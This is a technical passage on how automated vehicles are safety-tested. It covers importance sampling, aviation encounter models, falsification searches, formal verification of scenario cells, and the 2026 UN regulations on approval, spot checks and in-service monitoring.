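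They estimated how often the vehicle came dangerously close to the other car. Importance sampling reached the required precision after 364 simulated lane changes, and ordinary sampling after 5,900, about 16 times as many. The published speed-up is about 2,800 because it compares distances driven, and the simulation leaves out the 7.64 miles that a car on the road covers between one such lane change and the next. For this type of event, most of the gain therefore came from simulating only these lane changes, and testing on any scenario class involves the same kind of restriction. For crashes, which are rarer, the total speed-up was about 11,700, and for moderate to fatal injuries it was about 18,600.

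A whole drive is harder to weight than a single cut-in because its weight is the product of the ratios at every moment. If a simulator made the observed actions 1% less likely than in real traffic at each of 1,000 moments, the drive's weight would be about 23,000, and if it made them 1% more likely, about 0.00005. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid such extreme weights by having the surrounding cars drive naturally nearly all the time, when the ratio is 1, and make a hostile move only at selected moments.

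A 2023 refinement used a neural network to learn when the surrounding cars should make such a move. On a simulated two-lane motorway, this method needed about 91,000 tests on average to reach a precision that took 190 million tests in natural traffic. One way of training the network produced more and more crashes during training, yet the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Liu and colleagues used this approach in the other half of their 2026 assessment, running Autoware for about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test site with junctions and roundabouts. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times their figure for human drivers in Michigan. *TeraSim* (2025) reported an earlier estimate from the same simulator of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles after about 6,000 laps, or 2,000 times the human rate. Much of the fall in that ratio comes from the human figure, which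 rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles between the two publications. With the older human figure, the new ratio would be about 1,600.

The accuracy of such a crash rate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. The rates agree partly because the researchers adjust how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crashes resembles the records. They also gave Autoware the true positions of all other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out crashes that camera or radar errors would cause.

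The choice of hostile moves also rests on the assumption that the system tends to fail where human drivers would. Liu and colleagues rank the moves by how likely they are in traffic and how likely a human driver would be to crash. A weakness that no human shares, such as the invented pocket, gets no extra tests and turns up only as often as the simulated traffic produces it. Some faults did turn up that way. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a car that was edging in and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. The published crash rate comes from the tests that uncovered the fault, so the repaired version would need a new estimate.

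Engineers have also begun to try such methods on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics as another vehicle cut in ahead of it on a motorway, with random errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 ordinary random runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit anything. By the zero-failure rule, this supports a collision probability below 0.15% for that cut-in and that level of error.

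Two methods that learn which errors are dangerous then each found collisions within 300 runs. One caused a collision in 94.6% of its runs and the other in 3.1%. These figures don't estimate how often the system would crash under the original errors, because the methods steered the runs towards dangerous errors and Warner and colleagues did not reweight the results to correct for this. The method with more collisions tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. The two methods show that collisions can happen, while the 2,000 runs without a collision limit how common they can be.

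If each test is expensive, engineers may prefer a small, fixed set of weighted tests. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from 55,920 fifteen-second stretches of ordinary American driving and 90 crashes in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. Their algorithm selects 118 of these cases, spread widely enough to include rare ones, and weights them so that together they resemble the whole collection. They then use the weighted passes and failures to calculate how many times riskier the system is than human drivers.

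In their comparison, methods that matched ordinary traffic tended to miss rare, risky cases, while methods that sought out rare cases misrepresented traffic as a whole. The weights correct that distortion, but 118 is still a small number of tests. If the tests were random draws and the system passed them all, they would support only the claim that it fails in fewer than 2.5% of fifteen-second stretches, a very poor level for a vehicle. Any stronger claim has to rest on how the tests were selected and weighted.

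Sampling that adapts to the system under test has another drawback for authorities. Min and colleagues point out that two systems will then face different tests, which makes it hard for an independent laboratory to treat manufacturers alike. Importance sampling keeps the two estimates comparable in principle, since both refer to the same traffic, but a manufacturer that fails may reasonably object that its competitor was not tested on the same cut-in.

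### Encounter models in aviation

Engineers use random sampling to assess systems that prevent aircraft from colliding. TCAS, now in service in many countries, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) reports that engineers have assessed both systems by simulating large numbers of random encounters.

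The encounters come from an encounter model, which describes probabilistically how aircraft behave near each other. It plays the same role as the exposure distribution of a scenario class. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that engineers build such a model by searching radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close and extracting variables that describe each encounter. Many models represent these variables in two Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend on which. Engineers can then generate as many new encounters as they like that preserve these dependencies.

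One widely used set of aircraft encounters comes from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. Its model accounts for air traffic controllers, who often intervene with both aircraft and so make their flight paths depend on each other.

Actual collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass dangerously close. They summarise the result as a risk ratio, which *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) defines as

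risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

If 1,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system and 50 do with it, the ratio is 0.05. This ratio compares the system with a benchmark, so the near collisions it prevents can offset those it causes. Of the 50, perhaps 40 are encounters that the system failed to resolve and 10 would have ended safely without it. The ratio counts both kinds equally, although pilots probably would not.

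*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on which large encounter set was used. A single percentage would therefore mean little without a description of the encounters. The 2023 paper on air taxis assumes a risk ratio of 0.005 for ACAS X, meaning that the system prevents 199 of every 200 near collisions. Air taxis making short flights over a city may have quite different encounters from those in the radar data, in which case the ratio would also differ.

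The purpose of the system also matters. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters designed to trigger a last-moment manoeuvre may be unsuitable for testing a drone that is supposed to keep well clear of other aircraft, because the aircraft may already be too close when the encounter begins.

Engineers have extended the models to particular aircraft and procedures. One set covers encounters between a hovering aircraft and others that loiter, pass through, take off or land. There may be too little data on new types of aircraft to build an accurate model, so engineers have to use judgement to fill in part of the distribution. They can still generate a million encounters from it and get a very narrow error range, but that range includes only sampling error, not error in the model.

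## Searching for failures and proving there are none

Random testing chooses each test without using the results of earlier ones. Falsification uses those results to decide where to test next, so it can find a failure in far fewer runs. If it finds no failure, though, it is hard to know what to conclude. Formal verification instead tries to prove that no failure exists anywhere in the class.

### How falsification works

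A falsification tool repeats a short loop:

1. Run a test with chosen parameter values.
2. Compute the safety margin from the recorded run.
3. Stop if the margin is negative, because the system has failed.
4. Otherwise, give the values and the margin to an optimiser, which chooses the next values.

A simple optimiser can search for failures in the earlier system that waits 0.5 seconds in the invented cut-in class and then brakes at 6 m/s². It changes one parameter at a time and keeps any change that reduces the smallest gap.

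| Run | Speed difference | Starting distance | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 km/h | 20 m | 14.7 m |
| 2 | 30 km/h | 20 m | 10.0 m |
| 3 | 30 km/h | 12 m | 2.0 m |
| 4 | 40 km/h | 12 m | −3.8 m, a collision |

With only "pass" or "fail" as the result, the first three runs would have given no direction to the search.

Many requirements apply over a period of time. Engineers write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language that gives each run a number, called the margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. The optimiser sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three,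 so it searches over ten parameters. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a margin of 0.42, so the car narrowly meets the requirement. Full throttle throughout gives a margin of −0.21, which is a failure.

### What different optimisers learn

Evolutionary search keeps a population of tests and favours those with the smallest margins, meaning those that came closest to failure. It creates new tests by mutation, which makes small random changes, and crossover, which combines the values of two earlier tests. It does not model the parameter space as a whole, and it discards the results of harmless tests once they drop out of the population.

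Bayesian optimisation uses every run, including those without a failure, to fit a statistical model that predicts the margin at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is. The optimiser can then test points where the model predicts a low margin or is least certain. This makes good use of slow simulations, but the usual model assumes that the margin changes smoothly.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule for choosing actions, so that it earns more reward. *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) applies it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. The policy proposes parameter values and earns a reward based on whether the car hits the pedestrian, how close it comes, and whether it keeps a safe distance. After each batch of runs, the algorithm makes well-rewarded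 choices more likely. In other versions, the policy drives another car during the test, so it can learn when to brake or change lanes in response to the system under test. Learning takes many runs, and engineers may have to repeat it when the software changes.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model as the optimiser. The model receives the names of the signals as well as the numbers, so it can infer that more throttle leads to more speed. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, it needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools. On six, it typically found a failure in the first simulation, before a numerical optimiser would have any results to work from. But the benchmarks are public, so some may have been in the model's training data. Signal names would also be little help in finding faults with no obvious physical cause.

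### A Bayesian search with a known answer

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues, 2025) tested a motion planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed. The simulated car approached another vehicle on a straight two-lane road. The parameters were the two vehicles' speeds and the distance between them. The planner's constraints prevented collisions, but it could still fail by leaving the road while overtaking or by finding no valid plan at the start.

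The researchers first ran a full grid of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 simulations. The car left the road in 56 of them, and the planner found no plan in 52. They then ran four versions of the Bayesian search ten times each, to see how soon each version found one failure of each kind. Every search started with 15 spread-out tests and could use up to 150.

Two versions used a greedy rule, which tests wherever the model predicts the best chance of finding a result worse than any so far. When this rule used the car's sideways displacement as the measure of danger, 5 of 10 searches missed one kind of failure. After finding a case where the car left the road, the search kept testing nearby cases. With the planner's own status as the measure, 2 of 10 searches missed one kind of failure. Awasthi and colleagues report no such misses for the other two versions, which used a less greedy rule called Thompson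 sampling.

The median search needed fewer than 100 simulations to find each kind of failure, compared with 1,331 for the grid. Random sampling would have been a fairer comparison, because finding one failure of each kind doesn't require a full grid. In the grid results, each kind of failure occupies about 4% of the class, so random tests would find both after about 37 runs on average, and 150 random tests would find both about 99.6% of the time. The greedy searches were therefore much less reliable than random sampling would have been, and the published medians do not show that the other versions were faster.

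The researchers then added the car's sideways starting position, wind gusts and road friction, which raised the grid to 19,800 simulations. The car left the road in 31% of these and found no plan in 3.6%. One search guided by sideways displacement needed 472 simulations to find a case with no plan, whereas random sampling would need about 28 on average. The search was slow because a car without a plan never moves sideways, which by this measure looks like a harmless run. Alternating between the two measures made the search faster and more consistent.

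### Reinforcement learning compared with random tests

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with random search. The researchers tested two driving programs, which others had trained by reinforcement learning, in a simple two-dimensional simulator. One other car shared a two-lane road with the system under test. At each step, this other car could change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before. Each method had 4,000 tests, and the researchers repeated every comparison at least ten times.

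Random search chose the other car's actions by chance. A genetic algorithm evolved a fixed sequence of actions for each test. Two reinforcement learners chose actions as the test ran. The first earned a reward for any collision, the second mainly for collisions in which the other car had left the system enough room to react. The full method, Dynasto, used the second type of learner for 3,000 tests. It then used a genetic algorithm for 1,000 more, replaying the successful action sequences from different starting positions, speeds and lanes.

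The researchers counted only distinct failures in which the other car had left enough room. By that count, the genetic algorithm clearly beat both random search and the learner rewarded for any collision. The learner rewarded for valid collisions did even better, and Dynasto found about 60% to 70% more failures than that learner alone. So the choice of reward mattered as much as the choice of optimiser. However, both systems were small research programs, and the tests involved only two vehicles.

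The rule for "enough room" also affects what the search can find. Humeniuk and colleagues compute the required distance as

d = (v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 0.2·v_f + 5

where v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l that of the car ahead, in metres per second. The formula allows for the car ahead braking to a stop. If it is 35 km/h slower than an ego vehicle at 60 km/h, the required distance is about 31 m. In the invented failure pocket, at speed differences of 33 to 37 km/h and starting distances of 28 to 32 m, the gap has shrunk to at most 23 m one second later, when the other car reaches the lane line. This rule would discard every collision in the pocket as the other driver's fault, although the regulation's performance model 1 avoids them all when the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s.

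### Many failures, few faults

A search that has found one failure can easily produce a thousand more by changing the speed or distance slightly. If they all come from the same small range of scenarios, one repair removes them all. Ten failures of different kinds reveal more about what is wrong with the system than a thousand similar ones.

To group similar failures, Humeniuk and colleagues first removed near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds in the last eight steps before the collision. They then described each remaining failure as a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes, brakes again, collision". They measured the difference between two failures as the number of events that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. An algorithm then grouped the most similar sequences.

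Roughly 200 distinct failures per system fell into about 12 patterns. In one pattern, the system changed lanes too close to a neighbouring car. In another, it failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. Counting patterns instead of failures also changed the comparison between search methods. In one of the systems, searching for starting conditions with a genetic algorithm produced 31% more failures than searching at random, but across the experiment the number of patterns did not differ statistically significantly between the two methods.

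The number of patterns may differ from the number of faults. A late reaction could cause both a rear-end collision and a bad lane change, and two software errors could produce the same sequence of events. Even so, counting patterns shows how widely a search has explored better than counting collisions does. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) therefore reports the number of distinct collision types and the number of search steps needed to find them all, alongside the total number of collisions.

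### What an empty search shows

An engineer can calculate an upper limit on the failure probability from 300 random tests that find no failure. The same calculation does not apply to 300 falsification runs that find none, because the optimiser chose each test based on earlier results. Unlike importance sampling, falsification has no weights to correct for this.

Hauer and Holzmüller (2019), in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*, propose searching each scenario class for the case in which the system behaves worst. This case is specific to the system, unlike a hardest case fixed in advance. If the system stays within its safety limits there, they assume that it does so throughout the class. This would follow if the optimiser had found the smallest safety margin in the class. But optimisers of this kind are not guaranteed to find it, and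 Hauer and Holzmüller acknowledge that testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults.

The weight of an empty search depends on the chance s that the search would have found a failure if there had been one. If an engineer initially gives the existence of a failure a probability p, an empty search changes that to

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If there is a 50% probability that a system has a failure, and a search with a 90% chance of detecting a failure if one exists finds none, the probability falls to 9%. If the search has only a 20% chance of detecting it, the probability falls only to 44%, however many simulations the search used.

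The chance of finding a failure varies widely between tools and problems. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the tool FReaK found failures with very few simulations on most of a set of public benchmarks. On two others it found none, although another tool did. The chance also depends on the tool's settings. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) varied one parameter of a search method on 39 problems. On 34 of them, the share of searches that found a failure changed by between 2 and 62 percentage points.

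The invented pocket would be especially hard to find if the system loses track of the other car there but brakes normally everywhere else. Just outside the pocket, at 32.5 km/h and 30 m, the system keeps a gap of almost 19 m. An optimiser that searches for smaller gaps would move towards short distances and away from the pocket, whereas one random test in 75 would land in it.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a method that also searches around near misses. In the CARLA simulator, the method exposed about 2.3 times as many failures as a random approach and was 2.49 times as fast. Near misses are therefore often a useful guide, but they can't lead a search to a fault that gives no warning.

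Engineers can estimate the detection chance by planting known faults in copies of the system, as Birkemeyer and colleagues did with their cruise control. Whoever runs the search should not know where the faults are. If the search finds all 20 planted faults, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the detection chance is above 86%, but only for faults of the kind that were planted. For example, finding only late-braking faults would not show whether the search can detect a camera that loses track of a car at one particular distance.

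Another check is to run the search on a problem with a known answer, such as Awasthi and colleagues' grid. *TESTNAV* (2026), which tests combinations of disturbances to a system's input, scores search methods by how much of a known target set they recover as testing proceeds. In one comparison, its own method scored 0.704, a greedy search 0.557 and a random search 0.510, so the greedy search was only slightly better than the random one. Repeating a search from new starting points helps if its misses are due to chance. If a greedy search misses half the time, five independent attempts would all miss only about 3% of the time. Repetition will not help if the safety margin leads every attempt away from the failure, so it is sensible to reserve some runs for random tests.

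### Mapping the boundary between passing and failing

A single failure shows that a problem exists, but not how large it is. To repair the system or limit the conditions in which it drives, engineers need to know where failure begins. A boundary search looks for pairs of nearly identical scenarios, one that the system passes and one that it fails.

When only one parameter varies, the search can locate the boundary between failing and passing by repeatedly halving an interval. For example, when the other car is 35 km/h slower, the system that waits 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² fails at a starting distance of 5 m and passes at 45 m. Six more tests, at 25, 15, 10, 12.5, 13.75 and 13.125 m, show that the boundary lies between 12.5 and 13.125 m. A grid with equally fine steps over the same range would need 65 tests.

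With several parameters, the boundary between passing and failing tests is a surface. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) estimates it with a classifier that places the surface, which can be curved, as far as possible from the nearest test on either side. Each new result near the surface improves the estimate, so the search runs few tests on cases that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

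The map shows only the boundaries the search has found. If the system also had the invented pocket, the halving search above would miss it, because it makes no test between 28 and 32 m. It would locate the edge of the short-distance failures to within 63 cm, and an engineer might conclude that everything beyond 13.125 m is safe.

### Proving that a whole cell is safe

Formal verification works with sets of situations instead of single runs. Its main tool for moving vehicles is the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicles could be in at a given time, starting from anywhere in a chosen set of starting states. If no reachable set up to a chosen time contains a collision, then no run from those starting states can lead to a collision by that time.

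Take the cell of the invented class with speed differences of 30 to 35 km/h and starting distances of 25 to 30 m. Assume that the system reacts within 0.6 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² or more, and treat the other car as already in the ego vehicle's path. The smallest gap occurs with the shortest distance, the largest speed difference, the slowest reaction and the weakest braking. If the other driver holds her speed, it is

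25 − 0.6 × 9.72 − 9.72²/10 ≈ 9.7 m

This covers all the points in the cell, with no assumption about how a result at one point carries over to the next.

Real vehicles move in more complicated ways, so verification tools usually compute a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain the reachable set. If the larger set contains no collisions, the cell is safe. If it does contain a collision, the cell may still be safe, because the collision may lie in the part that the simplification added. The tool can then divide the cell and try again.

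Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, measure progress by the share of the parameter space that has been verified:

verified share = verified volume / total volume

With cells of 5 km/h by 5 m, the method proves that 38 of the 48 cells in the invented class (79%) are safe. Sideways speed makes no difference here. Halving the cell size in both dimensions raises the share to 83%. Even smaller cells would bring it close to 88% but no higher, because the assumptions allow a collision in the remaining 12%. Test coverage, by contrast, falls as the cells shrink.

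Zhao and colleagues apply the same ratio to ordinary tests by giving each passed test a volume around it. If a test counts for 2.5 km/h, 2.5 m and 0.125 m/s in either direction, the invented class needs

(30 × 40 × 1) / (5 × 5 × 0.25) = 192 tests

If these were the 192 tests of the shifted fine grid, which all miss the pocket, the system would have a verified share of 100% even though it always crashes in 1.3% of the class. Zhao and colleagues call it optimistic to assume that everyone accepts a volume for each test. A verified share therefore means little unless it is clear whether it came from proofs or single tests.

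Reachable sets can also show where a collision is physically unavoidable. Engineers work backwards from the collision to find the states from which every possible action leads to it. With instant braking at 1 g and no steering, a car closing at 40 km/h needs about 6.3 m to avoid a collision, whereas performance model 1 needs 24.1 m.

### Assumptions about other drivers

The proof for the cell above assumed that the other driver holds her speed. The table shows what happens if she may also brake.

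| What the other driver may do | Smallest possible gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold her speed | 9.7 m | Verified |
| Brake at up to 1 m/s² | 5.7 m | Verified |
| Brake at up to 3 m/s² | None, a collision is possible | Not verified |

A proof that allows for everything other drivers could do can verify little of a busy road as safe. Zhao and colleagues point out that the ego vehicle would collide every few seconds if every other driver were trying to hit it. A proof that assumes everyone obeys the traffic rules, however, underestimates the risk. Many methods make assumptions between these extremes, such as limiting how hard others can accelerate or excluding unlikely movements. The proof then holds only if other drivers stay within those limits, and traffic data are needed to measure how often real drivers exceed them.

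The proof also needs a model of the system under test. Reachable sets are easiest to narrow down when the engineer knows exactly how the software chooses its actions. Zhao and colleagues say that when a manufacturer keeps its software secret, engineers have to use searches such as evolutionary or Bayesian optimisation instead. Even with full access, a more realistic model of the vehicle takes longer to compute, and simplifying it can remove the behaviour that causes a crash.

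### Neural networks and large systems

The proof for the cell assumes that the system reacts within 0.6 seconds, but it does not cover how the system detects the other car. In the part of the cell that overlaps the invented pocket, the system loses track of the car and does not brake, so it crashes in a region that was supposedly proved safe. The mathematics is correct, but the assumption about reaction time is false, and checking it requires verifying the perception software.

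Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks. A typical proof starts from one image and shows that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A verification tool calculates upper and lower limits for the values in each layer of the network. If the limits are too loose to prove the property, the tool divides the problem into smaller cases. Such a proof doesn't yet show that the network recognises every car at 30 m, because moving the car changes the image by far more than that small amount, and nobody has a precise mathematical description of every image that contains a car.

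Tools for proving that neural networks have no violations compete every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The scoring reflects how serious a false proof would be, since a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply an input that causes it. The organisers can check that input by running the network once, but no single run can confirm that there are no violations.

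The developers of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, report a new technique that discards parts of the problem already shown to be safe. For one kind of network used in control, it reduced the problem size and running time by more than half. Another entrant, CORA, can also analyse a network together with the machine it controls, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance for a given time. That is closer to a scenario class than a question about a single image is, but still far from a complete driving system with cameras, tracking and planning.

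Some developers accept a weaker result to handle larger networks. The tool NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled results to set limits that hold with a stated probability. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this method works better on large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. It therefore cannot prove that the class contains no failures.

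## How approval authorities test a class

Manufacturers run most of the grids, random samples and searches behind an approval, because they own the software, the simulators and the driving records. The approval authority examines how the manufacturer produced this evidence and looks for gaps in it. The authority also runs its own tests, but these cover only a few scenarios, while the manufacturer's evidence may span the whole class.

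### What a few spot checks can find

Suppose an authority draws ten tests at random from a class, and the system fails in 1% of that class. The chance that at least one of the ten ends in a failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

so the system gets through about nine times in ten. For the invented failure pocket, which fills 1/75 of the cut-in class, the chance is 12.6%.

| Share of the class that fails | Chance that 10 tests find it | Chance that 50 tests find it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
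|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 59 |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 30% | 97.2% | Over 99.9% | 9 |

The same figures apply to false evidence. If 30% of the passes that a manufacturer reports are wrong, ten random checks will almost certainly expose at least one. If 1% are wrong, the checks will probably miss them all. Spot checks can catch a careless or dishonest test programme, but a manufacturer whose only errors are in one small pocket of scenarios will usually get through.

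Spot checks also reveal more about a system's general quality than about any one class. If an authority runs ten tests in each of 100 classes, a system that fails in 1% of the scenarios in every class will fail about ten of the thousand tests, and will almost certainly fail at least one. If the system fails in 1% of the scenarios in only one class, the tests have a 9.6% chance of finding the fault, because only ten of them are in that class.

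An assessor can improve the odds of finding the pocket by reading the evidence first. Suppose the manufacturer's records show few simulations of cut-ins at 30 to 40 km/h and 25 to 45 m. This region is a sixth of the invented class, and the pocket fills 8% of the region. Ten random tests there would have a 57% chance of finding the pocket. They would miss a pocket anywhere else, so this approach works only when the manufacturer provides enough detail to show where its testing was thin.

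### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules, with the same technical requirements, for systems that do all of the driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under an international agreement of 1958, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under another of 1998. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, vehicles produced in one country of the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

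Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to have a safety management system and a safety case, carry out credible testing, and monitor the vehicles after they go into service.

The safety management system is the way a company organises its safety work. Drafts of the official guidance, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), cover the system's safety policy, lines of responsibility, training plans and channels for passing on information. Because an audit of this system examines the company rather than the car, it can show whether engineers who find a failure pocket have the authority to delay a release, but not whether a pocket exists.

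The safety case connects claims about the vehicle to evidence. For the invented class, a manufacturer might claim that its system avoids every preventable collision. It could argue that the system passed a grid of simulated tests, that the steps between tests were small enough, and that the simulator matches the real car. The evidence would be the test records and track measurements. An assessor can question each link separately, for example by asking why steps of 5 km/h are small enough.

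Testing has to combine simulation, test tracks and real roads. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that under the draft GTR, authorities evaluate whether the test environments and evidence are suitable. They may also require demonstrations, audits or additional tests.

The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation No. 157 includes two simulated drivers as guidance on what that means, whereas the new rules use the phrase as a general concept. Under a guidance proposal from July 2026 (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs), manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. Each manufacturer would then in effect propose its own reference driver. The choice of driver can change the result, since the two in Regulation No. 157 give different results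 for roughly 12% of the invented class.

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

### Whether the rules are in force

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that it was still a draft when the Secretary-General received it on 28 July, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported at the time of the vote that the rules would take effect in about a month. Countries in the 1958 agreement have six months to object to a new regulation. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, told AFP that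 he expected them to take effect in January 2027. That fits the usual pace, since UNECE's *WP.29* (2026) lists new regulations that the forum adopted in March as expected to take effect on 20 October 2026, about seven months later.

The GTR, by contrast, binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that the GTR entered the agreement's global registry on the day of the vote, with the United States, China, the European Union and nine other parties in favour and three abstaining. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to begin adopting some or all of it, or to notify the forum in writing why it cannot. China's representative said in January that her country's own regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

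### What monitoring can add

According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft GTR requires manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on broader trends.

Monitoring can expose failures that spot checks miss. In the earlier example, a vehicle meets a cut-in from the invented class once every 20 hours, and 1 in 10,000 of these falls in the pocket, so one vehicle would crash there once in 200,000 hours. A fleet of a thousand vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, drives that many hours in 20 days. Monitoring would therefore find the pocket within weeks, but only as a result of a crash with another car.

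Regulators would prefer to detect rising danger before it leads to a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, which are measurements that might reveal such danger while vehicles are in service. Researchers tested time-based and distance-based indicators on the SHRP2 recordings of American drivers, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They scored how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving by using the area under the curve, which is the chance that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator would score 1.

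The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, so time to collision puts about one pair in six in the wrong order. Both indicators are clearly informative, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that an alarm with this error rate would mostly go off at harmless moments. The data also come from human drivers, whose crashes often follow a gradual loss of margin. The invented system keeps comfortable gaps even just outside its pocket, so its indicators would look safe until the first crash.

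### The guidance document and its coverage items

Because the rules contain few fixed tests, approval depends heavily on how assessors interpret them. A separate guidance and interpretation document explains the requirements paragraph by paragraph and suggests suitable evidence. France's representative stressed its importance for applying the rules consistently. Consistency matters most under the 1958 agreement, where approval by one country allows a system to be sold in all the others.

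The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes four items for judging how completely a manufacturer has tested:

- the operational environment, such as road type and weather
- behavioural competencies, such as changing lanes or giving way
- scenario types or categories
- compliance with the rules of the road

The proposal adds that assessors should consider how the items depend on one another, and that no single item can robustly document coverage alone.

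The dependencies matter because tests can cover every environment, competency, scenario type and road rule and still miss combinations of them. Suppose a manufacturer lists 4 environments, 5 competencies, 10 scenario types and 5 road rules. If every combination is possible, there are 4 × 5 × 10 × 5 = 1,000, but ten well-chosen tests can include every entry at least once. The manufacturer could then truthfully report 100% coverage of all four lists without having tested a cut-in in the rain.

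Even all 1,000 combinations would reveal little about any one class, because "cut-in" is a single entry on the list of scenario types, whatever speeds and distances the manufacturer tested. The four items help an assessor find missing classes, but the assessor also needs the ranges and step sizes to find gaps within a class.

### Varying the manufacturer's tests

A spot check can miss failures if the assessor has to keep to the manufacturer's own test points. In the invented class, for example, all 192 tests on the shifted fine grid miss the pocket, so an assessor who repeats some of them will see a pass every time. Moving the test at 32.5 km/h and 27.5 m to 35 km/h and 30 m would put it in the middle of the pocket.

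*ADS* (2026), an April proposal from the engineering association SAE International, would let assessors point out missing scenarios, request more evidence, and vary initial conditions, parameter ranges or assumptions about the environment. Assessors could make these changes up to the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) and could also examine how the system behaves when it leaves the ODD. The purpose would be to verify that the manufacturer's evidence is representative.

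The proposal also requires the variations to be reasonable and within what the test tools can do, and the assessor must be able to compare the outcome with the manufacturer's results or with the system's expected behaviour. Manufacturers would produce any additional evidence under agreed protocols. Agreeing on protocols protects them from arbitrary or impossible demands, but also lets them know in advance what the assessor will examine. A manufacturer could fix the behaviour in those cases and leave a similar fault elsewhere.

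Another SAE proposal (2026) describes the purpose of confirmatory tests, the authority's own tests, as verifying that the manufacturer's testing is accurate, except for road tests that nobody can replicate precisely. Accuracy is a narrower aim than representativeness, since in the example above all 192 reported results are accurate and the system still has the pocket.

The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) allows assessors to select confirmatory tests based on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. They may test inside the operational design domain (ODD), at its edge or outside it. Some of these tests may be simulated if they are within the simulator's capabilities.

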